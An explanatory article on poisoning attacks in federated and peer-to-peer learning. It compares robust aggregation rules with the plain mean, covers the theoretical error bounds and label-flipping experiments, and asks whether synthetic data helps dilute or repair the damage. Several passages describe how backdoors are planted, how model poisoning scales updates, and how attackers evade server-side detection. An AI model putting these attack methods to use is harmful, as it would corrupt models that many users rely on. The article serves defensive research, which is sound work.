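# Poisoned Local Data in Decentralised Learning, and Whether Synthetic Data Helps or Hurts

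## How devices train a shared model and how their data can be poisoned

Decentralised learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. A typical use is the predictive keyboard on a phone. What people type is excellent training data for guessing the next word, but few of them would want a company to copy it to a data centre. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists three systems that already worked this way: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

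Decentralised learning is attractive because it keeps each device's data private, but this also means that only the device's owner can check whether the examples are genuine and the labels correct. Someone who controls a few devices can train them on false data, and the resulting errors pass into the shared model. Attackers can now create false examples with programs that generate realistic images, text and speech, and defenders can use the same kinds of programs to create data for testing or repairing the model.

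### One round of federated averaging

In federated learning, the most common form of decentralised learning, a central server coordinates the devices, called clients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts so that the model makes fewer errors on a set of examples. One round of training goes as follows.

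1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples. It works through them in small batches, often several times over, and ends with slightly different parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends the new parameters, or just the change in them, back to the server. The examples stay on the device.
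4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\; w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients that trained in round $t$. A client with 600 examples gets twice the weight of a client with 300. The server has no access to the examples, so it cannot count them. A client with a very large dataset, real or invented, therefore has a large influence on the result.

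Averaging the parameters of two models does not generally produce a sensible model. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging relies on this second case, since every client in a round starts from $w_t$.

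Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federation. In one, the clients are thousands to billions of phones and similar devices, and only a small fraction of them train in any round. In the other, the clients are up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them train in every round. Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out that this further protection of clients' privacy also stops the server from tracing a suspicious update to the client that sent it.

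### Learning without a server

Peer-to-peer learning has no server. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes how each device trains a model on its own data, sends it to its neighbours in the network, combines their models with its own, and starts the next round from the combined model. Each device has its own version of the model, and there is no single global one. A change made on one device needs several rounds to reach devices several links away.

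This removes the bottleneck at the server and the risk that one failure halts everything. But each device must judge its neighbours' models with less information than a server would have. The arrangement is also open to a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many fake devices and connects them to honest ones. Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024) add in *DART* that participants routinely receive their neighbours' models, so an attacker can study them and design an attack to avoid detection.

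### What an attacker can change and see

An attacker may add devices to the system, break into other people's devices, or bribe their owners. Studies differ widely in what they assume the attacker can then do, and these differences explain much of the disagreement about how dangerous poisoning is.

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, assume very little. Their attacker can alter the training data on the controlled devices and nothing else, and needs no knowledge of the model or of the training software. This is data poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the local data, controls the training procedure, can rewrite the finished parameters before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round. Rewriting the update directly is model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues set out the two positions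 as they would apply to a large network of phones:

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Examples and labels on the device | The update itself |
| What the attacker sees | The device's own data | Also the shared model, whenever the server picks a controlled device |
| When the attacker acts | Once, before training begins | Repeatedly, adapting as training proceeds |
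| Plausible share of devices | Up to about 0.1% | Up to about 0.01% |

The shares in the last row are estimates, not counts of compromised phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, a team of four that included two people at Google, based them on earlier surveys and discussions with specialists. The estimates still rest on the sensible reasoning that altering the photographs on a phone takes much less access than breaking into the software that trains on them.

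Model poisoning is more powerful per compromised device than data poisoning, because a poisoned dataset can only produce updates that ordinary training could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient, the quantity that training uses to decide how far to move a parameter, is always 0 or 1, whatever data goes in. A model poisoner can submit 50 instead. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the difference in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Making the model produce the attacker's word half the time took 8 malicious participants with model poisoning and 400 with data poisoning.

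Attacks that use generators do not always fit neatly into either data poisoning or model poisoning. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classes them as data poisoning, yet it describes attackers who use the shared model to produce samples and then scale up the resulting updates. Scaling an update is model poisoning. Using the shared model also requires deeper access to a device, which limits how many phones an attacker can compromise. Shejwalkar and colleagues set aside data poisoning with this level of access as unrealistic, arguing that anyone who had it would choose model poisoning instead. Their argument is weaker for open systems, where people run their own copy of the training software and can read the model without breaking into anything.

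A further assumption is how much the attacker knows about the other clients. *PDLRecover* (2025), a study of how to restore a poisoned model, distinguishes attackers with partial knowledge, who have data and updates only from the devices they control, from attackers with full knowledge, who have every device's data and updates and know how the system combines them. Assuming full knowledge is useful for finding the worst case, but it is hard to imagine an attacker having it in a network of strangers' phones.

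### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack causes particular errors but leaves the model working otherwise, so people are less likely to notice it.

Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning. The attacker changes only the labels of the training examples, so that every picture of a dog on the controlled devices is labelled "cat". The devices then train normally, and their updates push the shared model towards classifying dogs as cats. The attack is targeted if it flips the labels of one chosen class and untargeted if it shuffles all the labels. If someone checks the labels, the attacker can use clean-label poisoning instead, which makes small changes to the examples and keeps their labels correct.

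A backdoor is a targeted attack that depends on a trigger. The attacker adds a mark, such as a small square in one corner, to some training images and gives them all the same label. A model that learns this association classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the attacker's label to any image with the mark. The trigger can also be a natural feature of the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image classifiers to misclassify cars with features such as a particular colour or a racing stripe, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the images that the model misclassifies.

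### Robust aggregation, and why honest clients look suspicious

A plain average gives no protection against a client that sends extreme values. If five clients propose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 for a parameter, the average is 22, far above four of the five values. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines and analyses two such rules. In computer science, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way. The median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, which is 3 in the example. The resulting model may therefore combine values from different clients and match none of the models they proposed.

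For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping the highest and lowest values in the example leaves 2, 3 and 4, which again average 3. The share discarded at each end must be at least the share of attackers, which the server can only estimate roughly.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduces Krum, a rule that scores each update as a whole. Given $n$ updates, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it, where $f$ is the number of attackers the rule should withstand. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

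Honest clients often differ from one another, although all three rules assume that they are similar. Each phone's data reflects its owner's habits, so no client's data is representative of the whole population. McMahan and colleagues made this a defining feature of the federated setting, and such data is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a small example in which nearly half of the clients hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1. The true average is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return −1, which discards the contribution of almost half of the honest clients.

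Robust rules can lose accuracy in practice even with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser across 20 honest clients with different data, in which some digits were much rarer than others. The plain average reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%, because the robust rules had in effect learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. Shejwalkar and colleagues found a different ranking with 1,000 clients and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The plain average and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. How much accuracy a rule loses therefore depends heavily on how the data is spread over the clients. As a partial remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose sorting the updates into small random groups, averaging each group, and applying the robust rule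 to the averages. The averages resemble one another more than the individual updates do, but one attacker can contaminate a whole group.

Defences that look for excessive similarity have the opposite problem. FoolsGold, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse examine, gives less weight to clients whose updates closely match, on the assumption that fake devices under one owner will behave alike. Honest clients with similar data also send matching updates, so FoolsGold needs an extra correction to avoid penalising them.

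*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that malicious updates can degrade the model while keeping plausible values, distances and directions. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) counts non-IID data as a security risk in itself, because attackers can exploit the skew.

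### How synthetic data comes about, and where it enters

Synthetic data means examples that software produced and nobody collected. Four techniques matter here.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The first, the generator, turns random numbers into an example, such as a picture of a handwritten 7. The second receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates which are real. Training improves these estimates while also adjusting the generator to cause errors in them, until the generated pictures are hard to tell from real ones.

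A diffusion model is trained to estimate the noise that its developers have added, in known amounts, to real images. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A label or a line of text, supplied at each step, guides what the image shows, such as a dog or a stop sign.

Speech synthesisers turn text into sound. Many first predict how the strength of each frequency should change over time, then convert that pattern into a waveform. Some can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, so they can turn one written command into hundreds of recordings in the voices of people who never said it.

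Dataset distillation adjusts the pixels of a few images directly, without a generator, until a model trained on them is close to one trained on the full dataset. The finished images may look like coloured smears and still train a passable classifier.

All of these techniques depend on real data, either on the device or in the earlier training of a downloaded generator. A client with three pictures of a rare disease cannot train a good GAN on them. A pretrained generator may supply more images, but it carries over the biases and errors of training data that nobody in the federation chose.

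Synthetic examples can enter a decentralised system in four places. The first is the attacker's dataset. *PCDM* (2026) describes an attack in which the controlled clients use a diffusion model to create poisoned data locally, without outside help, aiming to cause misclassification and avoid detection by the server. Second, honest clients can generate examples of classes missing from their data, which makes the clients' datasets more alike. Third, the server, which holds no client data, can generate a test set and check how well each update performs on it. Finally, after an attack, whoever maintains the model can train it further on synthetic examples, since the original data is still unavailable.

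Each use requires different data. An attacker wants plausible examples with harmful labels. A test set must have correct labels and cover what honest clients know, or the server will reject good updates from clients with unusual data. Examples for repair must cover enough of the original task that the model does not lose the ability to do it.

### Measuring the damage and the recovery

Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the model classifies correctly. Most studies report it first, but it can hide a complete failure on one class. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled dogs as cats on 40% of the clients. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%, which might be mistaken for the result of mediocre training, but the share of dogs that the model recognised fell to zero. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them can lower accuracy by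 at most ten points.

Per-class error, the share of examples in each class that the model gets wrong, shows such damage. Many papers instead report recall, the share the model gets right.

The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants, such as classifying dogs as cats or giving the attacker's label to images that contain the trigger. It has to be compared with the model's error rate when there is no attack. Without an attack, the model of Tolpegin and colleagues mistook 200 test images of dogs (20%) for cats, but only 16 aeroplanes for birds. A success rate of 20% would therefore be no evidence of an attack on the dog images, but would indicate a serious attack on the aeroplane images.

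For defences that try to identify malicious clients, the detection rate is the share of malicious clients flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest clients flagged by mistake. Both rates are needed to judge such a defence, especially when attackers are rare. If 10 of 10,000 clients are malicious, a defence that catches all 10 with a 5% false-alarm rate also flags about 500 honest clients, so roughly 98% of the clients it excludes are honest. With non-IID data, those honest clients are likely to be the ones whose examples the model most needs.

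Recovery from an attack is harder to establish than damage. After an untargeted attack, confirming recovery requires knowing how well the model would have performed without it. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a model that would reach 85% accuracy without interference but reaches between 78% and 82% under attack. An operator who has never seen the 85% will assume the lower figure is the best available. Operators of real systems can seldom train a second model without the attack for comparison, as experimenters can.

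Backdoors pose a worse problem because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger. Accuracy on those images may never fall, and if it falls and then recovers, the recovery does not show that the backdoor is gone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that, with model poisoning, a single attacker whom the server selected in a single round brought the backdoor's success rate to 100%. Attackers who made up less than 1% of participants could keep the backdoor in place without lowering accuracy on the main task.

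*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that when only one client attacks, later rounds of training may gradually overwrite the backdoor. But honest clients have no examples with the trigger, so their data doesn't directly correct the false association, and any forgetting is a side effect of learning something else. The only direct way to check whether the backdoor remains is to put the trigger on test images and measure the attack success rate. Researchers can do this because they planted the trigger. A defender usually has to guess what the trigger looks like, and a low success rate with a wrong guess is no evidence that the backdoor is gone.

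## What theory says about poisoned data and averaging

Researchers designed robust aggregation rules to withstand clients that can send any update. A client that trains normally on wrong labels is a much weaker attacker, and against such clients the plain average can do better than the robust rules. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves this for federated learning when the honest clients' data differ strongly from one another.

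### Why a wrong label has a limited effect

The simplest case in their paper is softmax regression, a classifier that has one set of parameters per class and gives each class a probability. For an input $a$ (a list of pixel values, say) with label $b$, the gradient for the parameters of class $k$ is

$$-a\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{b=k\}-p_k\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, and $\mathbf{1}\{b=k\}$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives a picture of a dog the probabilities 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for horse. With the correct label, the brackets are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. With the label "cat", they are −0.7, 0.8 and −0.1. The false label produces a larger gradient that points in the wrong direction, but each bracket stays between −1 and 1 whatever the label, and the whole gradient is never longer than twice the length of $a$.

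This limit depends on an image's pixel values, not on whether it is a real photograph. For softmax regression, a generated image with ordinary pixel values therefore has a limited effect too, although an attacker who invents images can choose much more freely which direction to push the model. There is no such proof for networks with several layers. Peng and colleagues instead measured a poisoned client's gradients while training small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and found that they stayed within bounds.

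### The error bounds

Let $f$ be the average loss of the honest clients, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Let $\delta$ be the share of clients with poisoned labels. The analysis uses five assumptions:

- The loss $f$ cannot fall below some fixed value.
- The gradient of $f$ changes smoothly, by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move.
- No honest client's gradient is further than $\xi$ from the honest average.
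- Gradients from single examples scatter around the client's full gradient with a variance of at most $\sigma^2$.
- No poisoned client's gradient is further than $A$ from the honest average.

All clients also take part in every round, hold the same number of examples and follow the training procedure. The bound for the plain mean holds without the limit $\xi$, and the bound for robust rules holds without the limit $A$.

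The main step for the mean is short. If every client sends its full gradient, the honest gradients average to $\nabla f$, so only the poisoned ones can move the overall average away from it. They make up a share $\delta$ and each is at most $A$ away, so they shift the average by at most $\delta A$. Over $T$ rounds, the squared length of $\nabla f$ then averages

$$O(\delta^2A^2)+\text{terms that shrink at least as fast as }1/\sqrt{T}$$

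The gradient would be zero if training had settled on the honest data, so the part that does not shrink measures the lasting damage.

For robust rules, the lasting part is $O(\rho^2\xi^2)$, where the rule's output can be at most $\rho$ times as far from the honest average as the most unusual honest client is. No rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when the attackers' share $\delta$ is under a third, or below 1 when it is a third or more. The two bounds have the same hidden constant, so when $\delta$ is under a third and $A<\xi/(1-2\delta)$, the mean has a smaller bound than even the best possible robust rule. With 10% attackers, this condition is $A<1.25\,\xi$.

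When each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size. The table gives the bounds for that case, omitting constants. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average, and centred clipping shortens updates that are far from a reference point.

| Rule | Lasting error | With 10% attackers | With 30% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.010\,\xi^2$ | $0.09\,\xi^2$ |
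| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | $0.016\,\xi^2$ | $0.56\,\xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | $0.020\,\xi^2$ | $9.0\,\xi^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | $0.10\,\xi^2$ | $0.30\,\xi^2$ |

The theorem for the mean still holds when the share of attackers is large, but its error bound grows. Raising the share from 10% to 30% multiplies the bound by nine.

Peng and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order $\delta^2\min\{A^2,\xi^2\}$ in the worst case unless it knows which clients are honest. For example, most clients might hold label 1 and a few label 2. The few may be attackers, or they may be honest clients with unusual data while the attackers hide among the majority. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must produce the same model, even though each case requires a different one.

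This makes the mean's error the best possible, up to a constant, when client data differ enough. The claim that the mean is more robust than the alternatives is weaker, because it rests on comparing upper limits on the error, and a rule with a higher limit may still do well in practice.

### How the mean does in experiments

The experiments support this caution. Peng and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with ten clients, one of which relabelled each digit $b$ as $9-b$. They varied how unevenly the digits were spread across the clients. The defences they tested included LFighter, which was designed for label flipping. It groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

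| Spread of digits | Poisoned client's labels | Mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | Centred clipping | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly even | All flipped | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Uneven | All flipped | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 83.1% | 94.5% |
| Extremely uneven | All flipped | 85.1% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Extremely uneven | None flipped | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 91.6% | 86.8% |

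The mean scores highest in the third row, as the theory would suggest, but scores 11 points lower than FABA and LFighter in the second. The last two rows show that flipping the labels lowers the mean's score by 9.5 points, at least as much as any other rule's. The mean still comes out ahead because it started higher, having discarded no honest client's contribution, so its advantage in this experiment has almost nothing to do with resisting the attacker.

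The theorem also offers little assurance against targeted attacks, because it bounds the gradient averaged over all the honest data, and an attack that ruins performance on one class may barely affect that average.

### When the result fails

Model poisoning removes the limit $A$, which makes the $\delta^2A^2$ bound meaningless. The mean also loses its advantage when the honest clients have nearly identical data. In that case $\xi$ is close to zero, so a robust rule has almost no lasting error, but flipped labels can still shift the mean by up to $\delta A$. In the softmax experiments with digits spread at random, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules.

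A harder question is what happens when attackers corrupt whole examples and not just labels. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, allow the corrupted clients to train on any data whatever, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Peng and colleagues. With $f$ corrupted clients out of $n$, no method of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

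$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\zeta^2$ is the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean, and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. A version of the trimmed mean in which clients send running averages of their gradients achieves this error even against full model poisoning, so defending against the stronger attacker does not worsen the final error guarantee.

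The two results are compatible because they assume different attackers. Peng and colleagues allow only attacks whose gradients stay within $A$, and Farhadkhani and colleagues set no such limit. The attackers' share is squared in the bound that uses $\xi$ but not in the one that uses $\zeta^2$, mainly because $\xi$ limits how unusual each honest client can be, whereas $\zeta^2$ limits only the average and so allows a few to be very unusual.

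Poisoned data can also do more harm than the limit on a single update suggests, because repeated small pushes in a well-chosen direction can add up to serious damage. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study personalised federated learning, where each user gets their own model. They prove that data poisoning can reproduce the effect of any gradient attack, provided the system guarantees that users with enough honest data will very probably get a good model. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) extends gradient attacks to data poisoning that lowers general accuracy, including in non-convex problems such as training neural networks, where the loss can have many separate low points.

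Whether the argument for the plain mean holds against an attacker with a generator therefore depends on how much freedom the generator gives the attacker. Plausible images with flipped labels are close to the case that Peng and colleagues analyse. Images that the attacker has optimised to produce a particular gradient are closer to the case that Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse, and the argument does not carry over to them.

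### The same result without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to peer-to-peer learning. Each device takes a weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models. The weights each device assigns add up to one, and so do the weights that all devices, including itself, assign to its model. As a result, every device's model counts equally in the average over the whole network, however well connected the device is.

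The error that remains after long training is again $O(\delta^2A^2)$, where $\delta$ is the share of poisoned devices in the entire network. This error is "topology-independent", meaning that it does not depend on how the devices are linked. The links do affect how long training takes, because information spreads slowly through a sparse network.

Robust rules depend on the arrangement because each device applies the rule to its own neighbourhood. What matters for them is the largest share of poisoned devices that any honest device has around it, $\delta_{\max}$. For robust rules that always follow a unanimous honest majority, Peng and colleagues construct networks in which the error is at least of order $\delta_{\max}^2\min\{A^2,\xi^2\}$. The comparison with the mean therefore rests on firmer ground here than in the case with a server. They identify three situations, all with very different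 client data, in which the weighted mean can do better:

- The poisoned share of the whole network is smaller than $\delta_{\max}$. In one test network the two were 1/10 and 1/9, which makes the predicted errors differ by a factor of only 1.23.
- The honest devices are connected only through poisoned ones. In a line of ten devices with a poisoned one between honest ones, a robust rule that ignores the poisoned device also cuts off everything beyond it.
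- The honest devices have few links to one another and many poisoned neighbours. In the test network for this case, nine honest devices formed a line and $\delta_{\max}$ was 1/3.

The mean still works on the broken line because the poisoned device, despite its false labels, runs the averaging step correctly and passes on what it receives. An attacker who also tampered with that step could block or alter the messages, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

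Several robust rules did better than the weighted mean in the experiments when every device had similar data. The theory also covers only devices that compute gradients on all their data at each step, whereas the neural network tests used small random batches.

### Attackers who miss some rounds

In a large federation, the server picks only some of the clients for each round, which the theorem does not cover. Take 100 clients of which 5 are malicious, and let the server draw 20 at random. The probability that it draws no attacker is

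$$\frac{\binom{95}{20}}{\binom{100}{20}}=\frac{80\cdot79\cdot78\cdot77\cdot76}{100\cdot99\cdot98\cdot97\cdot96}\approx 0.32$$

About 32% of rounds are clean, 42% contain one attacker, 21% contain two, and 5% contain three or more. In that last group, attackers make up at least 15% of the round's clients. Accuracy can therefore rise for a round or two and fall again even if the attack doesn't change and no defence is in place. Clean spells last 1.5 rounds on average. With 5 attackers among 10,000 clients and 20 clients still drawn each round, they would last about 100 rounds, and someone testing the model during one could easily conclude that the attack was over.

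### Diluting the attackers with synthetic examples

Federated averaging weights clients by their number of examples, so honest clients can reduce the attackers' influence by generating more data. Suppose that all clients start with equally many examples and attackers make up a share $f$ of them. If every honest client doubles its dataset, the attackers' share of the weight becomes

$$\frac{f}{f+2(1-f)}=\frac{f}{2-f}$$

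An attacker share of 10% falls to about 5.3%. The maximum shift attackers can cause in the average is proportional to their weight, so if $A$ stays the same, the squared error in the bound falls to 28% of its earlier value.

The calculation assumes that the server weights clients by dataset size and that the attackers don't respond. If the server weights all clients equally, the attackers keep their 10% share however much data the others generate. If it weights them by size, the attackers can keep their 10% by doubling their data too. Weighting by size allows synthetic data to reduce the attackers' share, but it also allows attackers to increase their share by lying about how much data they have. If they claim ten times their real number of examples, they get 36% of the weight even after the honest clients have doubled their data.

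Synthetic data can also change which aggregation rule works best. If honest clients use it to fill in missing classes, their datasets become more alike and $\xi$ falls. Lower $\xi$ helps robust rules, but the bound for the mean depends on $A$, which may not change. Balancing the classes could therefore remove the differences between clients that made the plain mean the better choice.

### How fast the damage fades

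A simple model connects these calculations to recovery. Let $x_t$ be the distance of one parameter from the value that honest data alone would give it, and let $a$ be the distance at which the attackers' data alone would put it. If the loss is a simple bowl with the same curvature for everyone, one round of averaging gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-r)\,x_t+r\,s_t\,a$$

Here $s_t$ is the attackers' share of the weight in round $t$, and $r$ is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) times the curvature. With a constant share $s$, the parameter settles at $s\,a$. When the attack stops, $s_t$ is zero and the poisoned part decays geometrically:

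$$x_t=(1-r)^t\,x_0$$

With $r=0.1$, half of the displacement is gone after about 7 rounds and 99% after 44. At the same $r$, with 5 attackers among 100 clients and 20 clients drawn at random per round, the parameter varies around $0.05\,a$ with a standard deviation of about $0.01\,a$, so the rebounds from random sampling are small. Clean rounds make the damage fluctuate, but they are too few to undo it. The swings would be large only if the system learned very quickly from each round.

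Geometric decay also holds for some losses that are not simple bowls. Farhadkhani and colleagues require only that the squared gradient norm be at least $2\mu$ times the excess loss, which some non-convex functions satisfy. Without random noise in the gradients, reducing an excess loss of $Q_0$ to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(L/\mu)\ln(Q_0/\varepsilon)$ rounds. If $L/\mu$ is 10, a hundredfold reduction takes about 46 rounds, up to a constant factor. Noise adds a term that grows as $1/\varepsilon$, so the last part of a recovery can be much slower than the first.

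This model differs from real networks mostly in ways that make recovery look too easy. A neural network's loss can have many low points, and an attack may leave the network near a bad one that honest training does not escape. Developers also often reduce the learning rate during training, which lowers $r$, so damage from a late attack fades more slowly.

Backdoors are the clearest exception, because the curvature in $r$ comes from honest data, which lacks the trigger. If a change to the parameters affects only images with the trigger, the honest loss is flat in that direction, so $r$ is zero and $(1-r)^t$ stays at 1. This theoretical model leaves out any forgetting that honest training causes as a side effect.

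### The missing quantity: how good the synthetic data is

The dilution calculation counts every honest example as correct. Suppose instead that honest clients double their data and a share $q$ of the generated examples have wrong labels. The share of wrong examples in the whole system is then

$$\frac{f+(1-f)\,q}{2-f}$$

This equals the original share $f$ exactly when $q=f$. With 10% attackers whose labels are all false, a generator that mislabels 10% of its output cancels the whole reduction in wrong examples.

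Equal counts don't mean equal harm, since random mistakes partly cancel out and attackers can all push the same way. Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse how the location of bad data matters. If every client has $b$ corruptible examples out of $m$, in addition to the fully corrupted clients, the best achievable error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f\,\zeta^2}{n}+\frac{b\,\sigma^2}{m}\right)$$

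In this formula, $f$ is the number of corrupted clients and $\sigma^2$ is the variation of gradients within a client's own data. If gradients vary more between clients than within them, the same fraction of bad data does more harm when it fills a few devices completely than when it is spread over all of them. Occasional generator errors on every phone may therefore be less serious than a few phones full of false data. However, achieving the error given by the formula requires a robust method, and plain averaging does not guarantee it.

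A generator shared by all honest clients can also introduce errors that the theorems of Peng and colleagues don't count. The theorems measure error against $f$, the average loss on whatever data the honest clients train on. If all of them add the same distorted images of stop signs, the loss on those images becomes part of $f$. Training could then reach zero error by this measure and still produce a model that fails on real stop signs. The theorems don't measure the quality of honest data, so checking it requires tests on real examples.

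## Experiments that corrupt real data on the devices

The theorems bound how far false labels can shift a model's parameters, but they don't predict how many images the model will then misclassify. Researchers measure the misclassifications by simulating a whole federation, often on a single machine.

### Relabelling one class

In 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues ran a label-flipping experiment that many later studies cite. They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the second of which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They divided the training images evenly and at random among 50 clients, which gave each client 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. In each of 200 rounds, the server averaged the models of five clients. The table shows the results, averaged over ten runs, when malicious clients relabelled all their dogs as cats.

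| Malicious clients | Dogs the model recognised | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | – |
| 2% | 69.2% | 0 |
| 4% | 66.0% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 61.3% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 43.8% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 19.7% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 0% | 69.2 |

The damage grows faster than the share of attackers. Doubling the share from 10% to 20% roughly triples the loss, and doubling it again to 40% nearly triples the loss again. This is similar to the bound for the plain mean, which includes the square of the attacker share, although that bound doesn't cover errors on a single class.

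The attacks hardly affected the classes they didn't involve. When 10% of participants were attackers, the targeted class lost about six points of recall in each of three CIFAR-10 attacks, while recall for the other eight classes changed by at most 0.34 points. Recall for the class whose label the attackers used rose by 1.6 to 3 points, presumably because a model that predicts a label more often also labels more of that class's real images correctly.

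An attacker can't pick the most vulnerable pair of classes just by looking at the model's ordinary mistakes. The unpoisoned model rarely confused aeroplanes with birds, but relabelling aeroplanes as birds caused a loss of 10.2 points at a 10% attacker share, more than the attack on dogs did.

The smaller effects are uncertain. Tolpegin and colleagues report a loss of 10.2 points for aeroplanes with 10% attackers in one set of results and 6.3 in another. For coats relabelled as shirts in Fashion-MNIST, they report losses of about 20 and 10 points. Differences of a few points between attacks therefore mean little, but the collapse at 30% and 40% is much too large to be noise.

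### Label flipping against newer defences

In *FedLAD*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested label flipping with even larger attacker shares. They used ten clients with uneven data and made two to eight of them malicious, each swapping two labels. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and sorting news articles into four topics. They compared their own defence with five others, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The attack success rate rose sharply for all five once more than half of the clients were malicious. Krum resisted the attack somewhat better than the other four but had the lowest accuracy.

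FedLAD keeps only models that are linearly independent, meaning that none can be reproduced exactly by scaling and adding the others. Xiong and colleagues report that it kept the attack success rate low with up to 50% attackers on CIFAR-10 and the news articles, and up to 70% on CIFAR-100. It is hard to see why this would work, because ten models with millions of parameters each, trained on different data, will almost never be exactly dependent. The rule should normally keep all ten and return the plain average. If that is what happened, the results would fit the theorems that favour the mean under label flipping. A run with plain averaging would settle the question and show how much damage the attack does without a defence, but Xiong and colleagues don't report one.

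### Network traffic and an accuracy of 4%

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024) report a much more alarming result in *Federated Learning Under Attack*. They trained a model to separate harmless from malicious network traffic, using two collections of recorded traffic called CIC and UNSW. The experiment had only two clients, and the attack changed some of the data on one of them. With 1% of that client's labels flipped, accuracy on CIC was 4.3%, compared with 96.8% without an attack. If the clients held equal shares of the data, the flipped labels made up about half a percent of all the training labels.

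The accuracy figure that Nowroozi and colleagues report appears to refer to ordinary test data with correct labels, although their abstract says they tested the models on adversarial data. To obtain the attack success rate for label flipping, they reversed every label in the test set and measured accuracy again. With two classes, any answer that is wrong by the true labels is right by the reversed ones, so the two figures should add up to one. In the 1% case they are 0.0428 and 0.9564, which add up to 0.9992. The attack success rate therefore adds no information to the accuracy figure.

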